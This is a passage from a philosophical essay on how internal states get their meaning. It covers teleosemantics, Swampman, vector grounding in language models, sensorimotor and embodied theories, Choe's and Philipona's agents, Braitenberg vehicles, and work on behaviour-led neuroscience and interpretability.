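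On Millikan's view, the frog's brain has misrepresented the pellet as food, but on Neander's, it has represented the pellet correctly, and the frog is unlucky that the pellet is not edible. The two philosophers could agree about every cell in the frog, everything it snaps at and everything its ancestors ate, so more evidence would probably not end the disagreement. Neander's answer suits a scientist who wants to explain how the frog processes what it sees, while Millikan's suits one who wants to explain why snapping benefits the frog. Perhaps the frog's signal has no single content that is right for both purposes.

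### Shea's account and Swampman

Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts with an outcome that a system reliably achieves through behaviour that evolution, learning or some other kind of feedback has stabilised. The next step is to find internal states whose relations to the world explain how the system achieves that outcome. The relation can be a correlation or a map-like correspondence, but the system has to use the state because of that relation. A state's content is the condition in the world that figures in the explanation.

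Suppose a pigeon learns to peck a panel when a red light comes on, because pecking then releases grain. One of its brain states occurs whenever the red light is on, and so also whenever the lamp is warm. The feeder responds to the light, not the temperature, so the state's correlation with the light explains why pecking in that state brought food. On Shea's account, the state therefore represents the light. If the feeder had responded to warmth, a pigeon with the same brain state might have represented warmth.

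Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment is a problem for any theory that relies on history in this way. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. Swampman walks and talks like the original, but he did not evolve and has never learned anything. Classical teleosemantics therefore implies that none of his states is about anything. Davidson said that Swampman cannot recognise the man's friends, because he has never met them, but many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts at all. Anyone who believes that an alien-built duplicate brain would have the original's experiences is likely to object to that conclusion.

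David Papineau, a defender of teleosemantics, replies that the theory is about what content turns out to be in the actual world, so an imaginary accident does not refute it, just as XYZ does not refute the chemistry of water. Shea's answer is less drastic. According to Landau and Keren, he accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but says that his states can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Dennett says much the same about a coin checker that reaches Panama by mistake. This makes Swampman's initial lack of content easier to accept, since it might be brief. It will not satisfy someone who thinks that Swampman sees a red apple as soon as he opens his eyes.

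Swampman also shows that an investigator can't always infer a brain's history from its structure, since a scan of his brain would suggest a childhood that never happened. A forester can tell a tree's age from its rings only because trees don't appear by accident, and inferring a brain's history from its structure depends on the same being true of brains.

### What counts as history in a trained network

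Language models get their history from training rather than evolution, and engineers can keep records of it. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In later stages, developers adjust it using feedback, often based on which answers people prefer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world. The states are vectors, or long lists of numbers, and the worry is that only human readers give them any meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier illustrated this worry with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts sending its own replies. Since the octopus has only ever dealt with signals, the word "coconut" in its messages doesn't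 seem to refer to coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to refer to something, both drawn from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about the thing, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. They think language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

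The second condition is harder to meet, because a prediction of text succeeds if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly argue that feedback after pre-training can meet this condition. If developers reward factual accuracy, an answer's success depends on the facts, and training will preserve internal states that help the model get them right. They argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position of the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions.

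One critic found it implausible that a "relatively marginal procedure" such as preference training could decide whether a model's words mean anything, when models without it are already so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since quite simple animals have meaningful states. Their reply is fair, but their argument has another weakness. Human raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so the states that training preserves might have the function of tracking what raters will accept rather than what is true. The same problem arises with the frog, whose internal state might have the function of tracking dark specks rather than flies.

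*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also uses training history to define success, following Shea. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. On any such view, two identical files of weights could differ in content if training had produced one and a random number generator had happened to produce the other, and comparing the weights would not reveal the difference.

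Other philosophers rely on the history of words. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes arguments by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen and by Steffen Koch that a model's words inherit their reference from the human uses in its training data. The same kind of chain connects "Moses" to a fig merchant in Kripke's story. Rhee accepts these arguments but finds them incomplete because they don't explain how the inherited reference becomes something inside the model that can guide its answers.

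A third proposal drops training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that a system's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict text. Its components get their functions from what they contribute, whether or not anyone understands them. The Romans did not know which minerals made their concrete last in seawater, but those minerals still had a function in it. This approach fits the aims of AI researchers, who usually want to explain how a model performs its present job. It also means that the content of the same weights could change when a company puts them to a new use, as the coin checker's did in Panama. The drawback is that content then depends on human purposes, so people who wanted to know whether a model's states have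 meaning of their own may feel that the proposal does not answer their question.

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved despite these proposals. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves now allow that the best theory for artificial networks may differ considerably from the theories designed for animals. In a 2026 post about their paper, they add that any contents models have may be partly or wholly alien, because training might favour states that track features of the world people have no concept for. In that case, an investigator could know a model's whole history and still have trouble putting its contents into words.

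### Brain reading and what an observer needs to know

Rainey's 2025 article *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* applies externalism to brain scanning. Researchers have used scans to reconstruct films that people were watching and stories that they were hearing, and some campaigners want new legal rights against mind reading. Rainey asks whether the brain is a sufficient basis for identifying mental content and, citing Putnam, Burge and others, answers no, or at most a qualified no. He does not try to prove externalism, because he thinks reasonable doubt is enough for his purpose. He thinks the scanners predict mental states from known correlations between brain activity and what people perceive or think, rather than reading thoughts. He therefore wants regulators to focus on the data and its uses, and he worries most that others will treat people as streams of data and ignore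 their own point of view.

The argument is a stronger objection to the phrase "mind reading" than to the fear that scans could expose private thoughts. Scientists who scan a volunteer already know which planet she lives on and which language she speaks, so they have much of the information that externalism says is missing from her brain. Even a scanner that could not distinguish thoughts of gold from thoughts of some Twin Earth metal could reveal that she was worrying about her wedding ring.

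Externalism does not imply that an investigator has to watch a system behave. Burge's patient behaves the same way in both communities, so a film of his whole life would not reveal which belief he has if it left out the people around him. A dictionary of the community's language would be more useful. For the two Oscars, the investigator needs a sample of lake water. The coin checker accepts the same coins in both countries, so testing it with coins would not help, but the franchise's purchase records might.

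Past behaviour matters on the teleosemantic view because a state's function depends on what earlier behaviour achieved. But an investigator can learn what it achieved from records or other traces, without having observed the behaviour. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, someone with a model's weights, its training data and a full account of the feedback it received might be able to work out what its states refer to without running it. Watching the model answer questions for a year might not be enough to work this out without any knowledge of its training.

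## The case that meaning comes from acting

On the teleosemantic view, behaviour matters because of what it achieved in the past. Supporters of embodied cognition give behaviour a more direct role, holding that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world as well as on the brain. Applied to meaning, the idea is that a state gets its content from a loop in which the system moves, the movement changes what its senses receive, and that change guides the next movement. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, compares all perception to a blind person getting to know a cluttered room by tapping around it.

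### The sensorimotor theory of seeing

Noë, a philosopher, had developed this view with the psychologist Kevin O'Regan. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic by remote control. A sea monster mixes up the cables, so the lights and dials in the control room no longer make sense and the levers work the wrong parts. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons and seeing how the display changes. For instance, if one lever makes a bank of lights shift together, the lever may turn the vessel and the lights may belong to a camera. The engineers are better off than one who can only read the voltages in an unlabelled device.

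O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position, because nothing in a nerve signal itself shows whether it came from the eye or the ear. They think the senses differ because different rules connect movement with sensory change, and they call these rules sensorimotor contingencies. When the eyes turn, the image shifts and distorts on the retina, and when they blink, it disappears. Neither movement affects sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. Other rules depend on the object. A coin's outline narrows to an ellipse as the coin tilts, while a ball's outline stays round. On this theory, seeing something means exploring it while using one's knowledge of such rules.

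This knowledge is practical. Most people couldn't describe how a curved surface distorts as they move past it, but they notice when new glasses change the rules. What counts as mastering the rules also depends on a system's purpose. A missile's guidance system has mastered them if it responds correctly as the image of its target shifts. The same hardware in a fairground ride might have to frighten passengers by lurching, so it would need to master different rules.

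The simplest example is a straight line, which a brain could detect without knowing how its activity encodes what the eye sees. If an eye moves along a very long line, the same receptors stay stimulated, so the pattern of activity in the brain stays the same. This would be true even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve, because scrambling an unchanging pattern produces another unchanging pattern.

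### The tactile camera and the kittens

Paul Bach-y-Rita, an American neuroscientist, built a device that turned the image from a television camera into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. It had at most about 400 vibrators, so the picture was very coarse. O'Regan and Noë report that users generally failed to identify objects while the camera was fixed. When they could move it themselves, they began to succeed, and with practice they perceived objects as out in space instead of on their skin. They could also switch the vibrators from the back to the forehead without difficulty.

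O'Regan and Noë regard this as confirmation of their theory, but a moving camera also supplies more information, since it shows an object from several sides. In one of Bach-y-Rita's anecdotes, a well-trained user was wearing the vibrators on his back when the camera's zoom suddenly enlarged the image. He threw his head back and raised his arms in front of him, as if something were coming at his face. The zoom startled him, so he presumably had not caused it, yet the vibrations still meant an approaching object to him. He may have needed to move the camera to learn what the vibrations meant, but he did not have to be moving it at that moment to understand them.

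In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate movement from the information it provides. They raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day when they placed them in pairs in a striped drum. One kitten walked in a harness attached to a bar, which carried the other around in a gondola. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. The active kittens later stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. Their passive partners did not do these things until they had spent about two days running free in a lit room.

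The tests measured whether a kitten's sight guided its movements, so they support a narrower conclusion than the common summary that the passive kittens did not develop normal vision. A passive kitten might have seen the drop without knowing what to do about it. It may also have learned in the gondola to ignore what it saw, since nothing it saw depended on its own steps, or it may have paid less attention. The psychologist Richard Walk later found that kittens that could not walk around but had toy cars to watch did respond to depth. So the experiment is good evidence that movement helps kittens learn to use their eyes, but weaker evidence that movement gives visual states their meaning.

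### An agent that sees only its own filters

In *Learning What the Internal State Means, Through Action*, Choe presents patterns of green lights and asks what they mean. The patterns are responses of the visual cortex to lines at different angles. A neuroscientist can discover this by showing an animal various lines and recording the responses. The rest of the brain has access only to the responses, yet people could tell a vertical line from a horizontal one long before neuroscience existed.

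Choe, Yang and Eng (2007), in *Autonomous Learning of the Semantics of Internal Sensory States*, put a simple computer agent in the brain's position. Its gaze covers a 31-by-31-pixel patch of a larger picture. It has four filters, each of which responds most strongly to edges at one angle: horizontal, vertical or one of the two diagonals. The agent's internal state is the number of the filter responding most strongly. The agent receives neither the picture nor any information about which angle each filter is tuned to. It can move its gaze seven pixels at a time in any of eight directions.

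Suppose the patch contains a diagonal line and filter 2 is active. If the gaze moves along the line, the next patch looks much the same, and filter 2 stays active. If it moves across the line, another filter will probably become active instead. The agent receives a reward for keeping its filters' responses steady. It has to move at every step, so it can't earn the reward by staying still.

The agent keeps a table with a row for each filter and a column for each movement. The entry R(s, a) reflects how well movement a has kept the responses steady when filter s was active. After each movement, the agent updates the table in three steps:

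1. It multiplies each filter's response before the movement by the same filter's response afterwards, and adds up the results. This gives the reward, ρ. Because the agent first scales the responses to a standard overall size, ρ is 1 if the pattern has not changed and −1 if it has reversed.
2. It adds a small fraction of the reward to the entry for that filter and movement: new R(s, a) = old R(s, a) + 0.002 × ρ.
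3. It rescales the row so that its entries add up to 1.

If an entry starts at 0.125, for example, a perfectly steady movement raises it to 0.127 before rescaling, while a movement with a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 0.124. The agent proposes movements at random but is more likely to carry out those with high entries. In a world made only of straight lines, each row should end up with 0.5 for each of the two opposite directions along the line and 0 for the other six directions.

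After 200,000 steps on a picture made of straight lines, the table was close to this ideal. The agent favoured moving left or right when the horizontal filter was active, and it favoured matching movements for the other filters. Its gaze had wandered at random before, but now it moved in long, straight runs. Choe and colleagues then used photographs of flowers, ducks and plants, with eight filters and sixteen directions. The results were similar but less tidy, because natural edges are often short and curved. The agent also learned roughly the right table from a real camera facing a house plant in an office.

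Choe and colleagues conclude that the learned movement can serve as the meaning of the filter's activity, because it runs in the same direction as the edge that caused the activity. One objection is that the agent has the same problem with its motor commands as it had with its senses. It learns to send command 3 when filter 2 is active, but it doesn't know that command 3 turns its gaze diagonally. Choe and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't need to know anything about the action as long as it can perform it.

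This reply is reasonable if understanding is basically a skill, but less satisfying if the filter's activity is supposed to represent that there is a diagonal edge here, because that representation can be false. If the agent makes the favoured movement and its filters change, it may have misrepresented the scene, or the line may have just ended, and the learning rule has the same effect in both cases.

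Choe and colleagues say that the method would not work well for smell or colour, since no movement resembles the smell of coffee the way a diagonal movement resembles a diagonal line. The method also depends on some structure in the surroundings, so an agent looking at random dots would have nothing to learn.

### Counting the dimensions of space

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) showed in *Is There Something Out There?* that an agent can work out how many dimensions the space around it has without knowing what its sensors detect or what its motor commands do.

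The method relies on compensation: a change is spatial, roughly, if an agent can cancel it by moving. If a chair moves a metre away from someone, it looks smaller, but she can restore the original view by walking a metre towards it. She cannot restore the view by walking if the chair's paint fades, so that change is not spatial.

The sensory input S depends on the motor commands M and the environment E, so S = φ(M, E). The agent has compensated for a change from E to E′ if it finds a new command M′ for which φ(M′, E′) = φ(M, E). If someone recoded all the inputs one-to-one, equal inputs would still be equal, so whether the agent has compensated does not depend on the code.

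The agent can then count the independent ways in which its input varies. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* for a later version of the program gives the formula:

d = p + e − b

Here p is the number of independent ways the input varies when only the agent moves, e is the number when only the environment changes, and b is the number when both happen. Variations that either the agent or the environment could produce count twice in p + e but once in b, so the difference, d = p + e − b, is the number of independent kinds of change the agent can compensate for.

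Imagine a creature on a straight rail with two lamps that can slide along it independently. Its inputs depend on its distance from each lamp.

- When only the creature moves, its input varies in one way, so p = 1.
- When only the lamps move, it varies in two ways, so e = 2.
- When everything moves, there are still only two distances to vary, so b = 2.

This gives d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is correct for a world with one direction of movement. Giving the creature an eyelid that dims both lamps raises p to 2 and b to 3, and d is still 1. But if the lamps are also on a dimmer switch, e rises to 3 while b stays at 3, so d becomes 2. The creature can now cancel a change in brightness by adjusting its eyelid, and the formula counts this as movement through space. An agent would need some other way to distinguish the eyelid adjustment from movement.

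In a three-dimensional world, the right answer is six, because a rigid object can shift in three directions and rotate in three ways. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tested the method in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, using a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, surrounded by nine small light sources. They randomly mixed the sensory signals into 300 inputs and controlled the head through 300 similarly mixed motor signals. The program found 14 ways in which the rat could change its own input, 27 in which the lights could change it (three for each light), and 35 altogether. The overlap was therefore 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the right number. The program also found motor commands that moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination. In a related simulation in *Learning agent's spatial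 configuration* (2018), a robot arm with a retina at its tip learned that the retina could occupy any point on a plane and face in any direction around a circle.

However, the space around the rat existed only as equations. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* argues that the notion of space requires only sensory changes that an agent can compensate for, whether or not physical space exists. The method therefore reveals a structure that many worlds could share. A rat on Twin Earth would also get the answer six, so the calculation would not reveal whether the liquid in its bowl was H2O.

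### Vehicles and evolved agents

Simple machines can show how much the surrounding body matters to an internal state. In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles with two sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience* (Shaikh and Rañó, 2020) explains how a vehicle's wiring affects its behaviour near something it can sense, such as a lamp.

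| Effect of each sensor | Behaviour near a lamp |
|---|---|
| Speeds up the motor on the opposite side | Turns towards the lamp, accelerates and hits it |
| Slows the motor on the same side | Turns towards the lamp, slows down and stops nearby |
| Speeds up the motor on the same side | Turns away and slows down as it leaves |
| Slows the motor on the opposite side | Turns away and speeds up as it leaves |

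Braitenberg playfully described the vehicle that rams the lamp as aggressive, and the one that turns away and slows down as a coward. But their circuits are identical when drawn without the body. Each has two separate wires, and each wire lets one sensor speed up one motor. An investigator with only the circuit diagram could not tell whether a signal in a wire makes the vehicle ram the lamp or avoid it. She would also need to know where the sensors and wheels are.

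Braitenberg himself concluded that building something that produces a behaviour is an easier way to understand it than watching it from outside. Behaviour can also mislead, since two quite different wirings lead a vehicle to a lamp. A skill that looks complicated may need less internal machinery than an observer expects. Shaikh and Rañó describe a simulated bat that avoided obstacles by steering towards the side with the weaker echoes, without any internal model of its surroundings. A researcher who found that one of the bat's signals varied with the distance to a tree might mistake that signal for part of a map.

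The American cognitive scientist Randall Beer used artificial evolution, keeping and varying the most successful candidates, to produce simulated agents with small neural networks. In one task, an agent moved left and right beneath falling objects and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent that Beer analysed moved under each object and scanned back and forth before staying or moving away. Beer had the complete equations for its network, but to explain how it told the shapes apart, he analysed them together with the equations for its body and the falling object. He treated the discrimination as something that the network, body and object did together over time, rather than as the moment when one internal state came to mean "circle".

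Beer's success shows that such systems can be understood, at least when they are small. But *Discovering space* (2018) reported that attempts to analyse robots that had learned spatial tasks from a single overall measure of performance had not yet untangled the robots' internal states.

### Perception without movement

People can perceive without moving, as paralysed people do. Most of them can still move their eyes, but in 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with a drug derived from curare. He stayed conscious and afterwards described what had happened around him. Veijo Virsu and Simo Vanni, who published a commentary alongside O'Regan and Noë's article, add that people can follow speech or music without moving their ears or body. They think movement helped shape the brain's perceptual machinery during evolution and childhood, but that the machinery can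 now work without it.

O'Regan and Noë reply that they also believe perception is possible without action, and that what matters is knowing how sensation would change if one moved. They borrow an example in which someone holds a bottle without moving her hand. She feels little, but has the impression of a whole bottle because she is ready for what she would feel if her hand slid up to the neck.

The reply answers the objection but brings the theory closer to internalism. If the knowledge is stored in the brain, a duplicate brain would presumably have it too. Conceptual-role theorists such as Block already treat what a state would do in other circumstances as part of its role, so they could accept much of the theory by counting bodily movements among the state's effects.

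The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2006) makes a more direct criticism in his review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*. He concludes that the connection between vision and action is causal, not constitutive, meaning that acting may affect what people see without being part of what seeing is. A child may learn the word "dog" because her father points at dogs, but pointing is not part of what the word means. The studies of kittens and the tactile camera fit this interpretation at least as well as Noë's. They show that movement helps with learning, and the camera user's startled reaction suggests that what someone learns by moving can persist after the movement stops.

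Another commentator, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, questions whether meaning can be tied so closely to particular actions. Rats learn the layout of their surroundings even when they have no immediate use for it, and can later use that knowledge for many purposes. Some cruise missiles navigate by comparing the ground below with stored maps, which seem to represent the terrain even though they are useful only for steering the missile. An action theorist can answer that a map gets its content from all the actions it could guide, but this connection is looser than the one between Choe's filters and their matching movements.

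The action may not have to be live. Philipona's program uses only motor signals and the sensory inputs that accompany them. If someone saved both and gave the file to a second computer, that computer could do the same calculation and get the answer six without having a body. A live agent can choose what to try next, and a file may not contain the movement that would settle a question, but a long and varied enough record would work as well. The kitten in the gondola had only part of such a record, because it received the sights without the commands that produced them. Someone who thinks that action constitutes meaning would probably still say that "six" meant nothing to the second computer.

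### The agent's problem and the observer's problem

Choe's argument is about an agent that has to make sense of its own states. It does not follow that an outside observer has to watch the agent act. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles. Their cats were anaesthetised and could not move, but they did not need the cats to act because they could see both the lines and the cells' responses.

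An observer who can see only the inside of a system has more in common with the agent, but she still needs some things the agent doesn't. In one experiment by Choe and colleagues, the agent learned its filters along with its table of movements. The rows of the table were in no particular order, and the researchers had to sort them by each filter's preferred angle before the expected pattern appeared. The order made no difference to the agent, which only had to find the row for the active filter.

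If the observer knew which way each command turned the camera, she could interpret the finished table without switching the agent on. A row that favoured the two commands for moving along a diagonal would belong to a filter for diagonal edges. Her knowledge of the motors would be an anchor, outside information that ties the internal pattern to the world. She could get it by examining the motors and how they are mounted. Without it, she would have only a table connecting unlabelled filters to unlabelled commands, and could not tell which of them involved diagonals.

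## The case for watching behaviour in a natural setting

Choe's observer had to know what the motors did before she could read the agent's table. With a brain or a large language model, she would first have to decide which patterns to study, since the system contains far more than she could check and nothing marks the important ones. Some neuroscientists think she should start by finding out what the system does in the surroundings where it evolved or normally works, because otherwise she won't know which hypotheses to test.

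This is a claim about evidence, so someone who thinks that evolutionary history or internal structure fixes content could accept it. Supporters do not always separate the question of what fixes content from the question of how scientists can discover it. Treviño, Arias-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroscience of Behavior*, write that neural activity "gains meaning only through detailed behavioral models". Taken literally, this implies that activity in a frog's brain has no meaning until a biologist models the frog's behaviour. It is more plausible that scientists need such a model to tell what the activity means.

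### Feathers and flight

The best-known case for this view is *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a 2017 paper by the neurologist John Krakauer and four co-authors. New tools had let researchers switch chosen neurons on and off with light and record from thousands at a time. Krakauer and his colleagues complained that many papers relying heavily on these techniques treated behaviour as a hasty addition.

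Krakauer and colleagues start from David Marr, a British vision scientist who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a bird, the problem is flying, the procedure is flapping its wings, and the parts include its feathers. Marr wrote in 1982 that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers: "It just cannot be done." Krakauer and colleagues add that someone who began with an ostrich feather would be unlikely to guess that flight exists. Someone who has seen birds flap their wings knows which feathers to examine and what to ask about them.

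A loose feather is a much poorer specimen than a whole brain, so the analogy proves little by itself. But Krakauer and colleagues think the same problem affects very rich data. They imagine having the game chip that Jonas and Kording studied and a complete record of its activity during a whole game. They doubt that even this would reveal how the chip is organised, because a researcher would not know which of the many patterns to pursue. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with the game. She would note where things appear on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip produces this behaviour.

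A barn owl has to locate sounds in the dark, and a sound from its left reaches its left ear slightly before its right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how a brain could use this delay. Signals from the two ears would travel towards each other along a row of cells, each of which would fire only if both signals reached it together. The earlier signal would travel further before they met, so the position of the firing cell would indicate the sound's direction. Biologists later found much of this arrangement in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recordings and anatomy alone would have led anyone to the idea. They may be right, but Jeffress got it by analysing a problem and did not need to watch owls hunt. His success is a reason to start by analysing the task, which an investigator can sometimes do without going into the wild.

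Research on mirror neurons shows how an interpretation of neural activity can go beyond the behavioural evidence. These cells, first found in monkeys, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform the same action. Some researchers inferred that the cells enable the monkey to understand the other individual's intention. According to Krakauer and colleagues, the experiments used behaviour to make the neurons fire but never tested separately whether the monkey understood anything. The inference could therefore be wrong even if the recordings were accurate.

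### The electric fish

Krakauer and colleagues' most detailed example of the need to study natural behaviour is the weakly electric fish. This fish surrounds itself with an oscillating electric field and finds objects in the dark by sensing how they distort it. When two fish with the same frequency meet, each interferes with the other's sensing, so they shift their frequencies apart. Biologists call this the jamming avoidance response.

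In 1963 Akira Watanabe and Kimihisa Takeda produced the response in a small tank by picking up a fish's own signal, changing its frequency slightly and playing it back. Their method gave later researchers precise control over what the fish sensed, and Walter Heiligenberg used the response to trace the circuit from the sense organs to the neurons that set the fish's frequency. Konishi, in *Behavioral guides for sensory neurophysiology*, calls this work an excellent example of behavioural analysis guiding the study of neurons.

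For years afterwards, researchers typically studied these fish by applying distortions across the whole body. The fish treat these wide-field signals as communication from other fish. Prey is small and disturbs the field at only one spot. Nobody fully appreciated this difference until a group that included Malcolm MacIver, one of Krakauer's co-authors, tracked fish in three dimensions as they caught prey and modelled the signal that reached the brain during each hunt. When researchers then applied narrow-field distortions like those from prey, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processed them differently from wide-field ones. A 2024 review, *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology*, describes several maps in the fish's electrosensory lobe, each of which seems suited to objects of a particular size and speed.

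The earlier researchers correctly described a real circuit for avoiding jamming. They would have been wrong to assume that it showed how the fish's brain handles electric signals in general, because they had tested only one kind. Watching the hunt gave researchers a reason to try a small, local distortion, though a lucky researcher might have tried one without seeing a hunt. The discovery itself still came from an artificial signal in a laboratory.

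For this reason Krakauer and colleagues count a response to a stimulus as behaviour only if it matters in the animal's natural life. Rodents, for example, flee when a hawk dives towards them but ignore birds of a similar size flying straight over. Researchers who showed rodents only birds flying straight over could record many neural responses and learn nothing about how a rodent's brain represents danger.

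### Belief and acceptance in language models

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply this argument to language models. They criticise a common way of looking for beliefs, in which researchers find a candidate state inside a model, often with a probe, and compare it with a list of features that beliefs should have. On one such list, the state should usually be accurate, fit with the model's other states, occur across many subjects and help produce what the model writes.

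An early probe for truth, trained on affirmative sentences labelled true or false, failed when other researchers tested it on negated sentences. Later versions did much better. But most true sentences are also ones that experts believe or that pass for common knowledge, so a probe may have picked up one of those properties instead of truth.

Friedman and Duede worry more about the distinction between belief and acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman drew in 1992. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may privately doubt that her client is innocent but accept it in court and plan her whole case around it. An acceptance can guide action, fit with other states and turn up in many subjects, so it may pass the listed tests as well as a belief would.

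Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by testing what makes each change. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas an acceptance may change with the stakes. Suppose a model treats a dose of a drug as safe when it answers a quiz question. An investigator could give the model the same evidence about the drug but say that a nurse is about to give the dose to a child. If the model stops treating the dose as safe, it may only have accepted the claim for the quiz. The result would not be conclusive, since the model might hold the same belief with the same confidence but answer more cautiously when a child could be harmed.

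Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to make such distinctions, and say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research project in itself. However, Bratman's test doesn't require the investigator to look only at the model's answers. She could also record its activations in both the quiz and the hospital, and see whether the supposed belief changes along with the answer. The example is a good argument for observing a system in varied situations, but a weaker one for studying its outputs rather than its internal states.

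Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. Researchers have found that when Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on a final word such as "hat" in advance while "cat" still influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams thinks this influence is in tension with the commitment that intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have firmly decided on a plan also keep a second one available and let it affect how they carry out the first. They think that studying the two internal states in isolation would not show which description fits, and that one would have to see what the system does when it has several goals and its first plan fails.

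### What counts as a model's environment

A language model has no forest or river, so Friedman and Duede propose conversation, broadly understood, as its environment. They describe four ways to vary it:

- **Training and standing instructions.** Researchers can change the material a model learns from, fine-tune it further, or alter the instructions its developers place before every conversation.
- **Prompts.** A user may ask for information, try to persuade the model or challenge its safeguards. Small changes in wording and order may also matter.
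- **Tools.** A model may be able only to write, or it may also be able to search the web, run code or send email.
- **The context window.** This is the text from the conversation so far that the model can still use. Researchers can shorten it, clear it or fill it with something else.

The first item, further training, differs from the other three because it changes the model's weights, so the researcher is then studying an altered system. This is much like breeding a new kind of fish, whereas the other three are closer to moving the same fish to different water.

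In a 2025 experiment that Friedman and Duede discuss, Jiayi Geng and colleagues varied the context. They first asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the subject or read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models' stated views had often changed, and their choices had shifted too.

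Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs. This is convenient for a company that wants to know the effect of long conversations on its product. The result doesn't establish what a model's internal states mean, but it does show that a state labelled at the start of a conversation may have changed by the end.

Friedman and Duede concede a good deal to internal methods. They think mechanistic interpretability is worth pursuing and may produce important results, but that it cannot be the whole inquiry or even the largest part of it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and hold that its results are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states. Friedman and Duede also leave open whether probes fail for some deep reason or only because today's versions are crude. They accept a limit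 on their own method too, since behaviour in one setting does not guarantee the same behaviour in another.

### Movements that looked like noise

A neuron in the visual cortex responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and researchers have often treated the variation as noise. In 2019 two groups filmed mice to measure how much of this variation correlated with the animals' movements.

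Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that could run on a floating ball. The mice had nothing to look at except, in some sessions, a grey screen, and an infrared camera filmed their faces. To separate signal from noise, the researchers divided the neurons into two groups and treated fluctuations as reliable to the extent that both groups shared them. Sixteen patterns of facial movement from the video predicted 31% of the reliable variance (a measure of how much the activity fluctuates), or 21% of the total variance. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movement together predicted only about half as much.

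The effect extended beyond the brain's visual areas. Stringer and colleagues recorded from eight parts of the brain at once with probes, and could predict about 22% of the total variance in neural activity from the mice's facial movements, and about 36% in the thalamus. When they showed the mice pictures, most of the movement-related activity continued as before, and the response to the picture was added to it.

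Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, recorded activity across the upper surface of the cortex in mice performing a task. Each mouse, with its head fixed in place, grabbed two handles, saw lights or heard clicks on one side, waited a second and licked a spout on that side for water. The researchers tried to predict the cortical activity from the events of the task, the movements it required and all the other movements the mouse made. Using all three together, they predicted 41% of the variance.

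| Information used | Variance predicted by this alone | Variance lost if it is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Events of the task, such as stimuli and choices | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Required movements, such as licking | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Other movements, such as whisking | 38.3% | 17.8% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller than those in the first because the three kinds of information overlap. For instance, a lick usually follows a light, so either one helps to predict the same activity. Some of the movements that the task did not require also occurred at regular points in it, so averaging over many trials did not remove them. Musall and colleagues found neurons whose average activity looked alike but reflected quite different mixtures of movement and thought, so someone without the video could easily have given them the same label.

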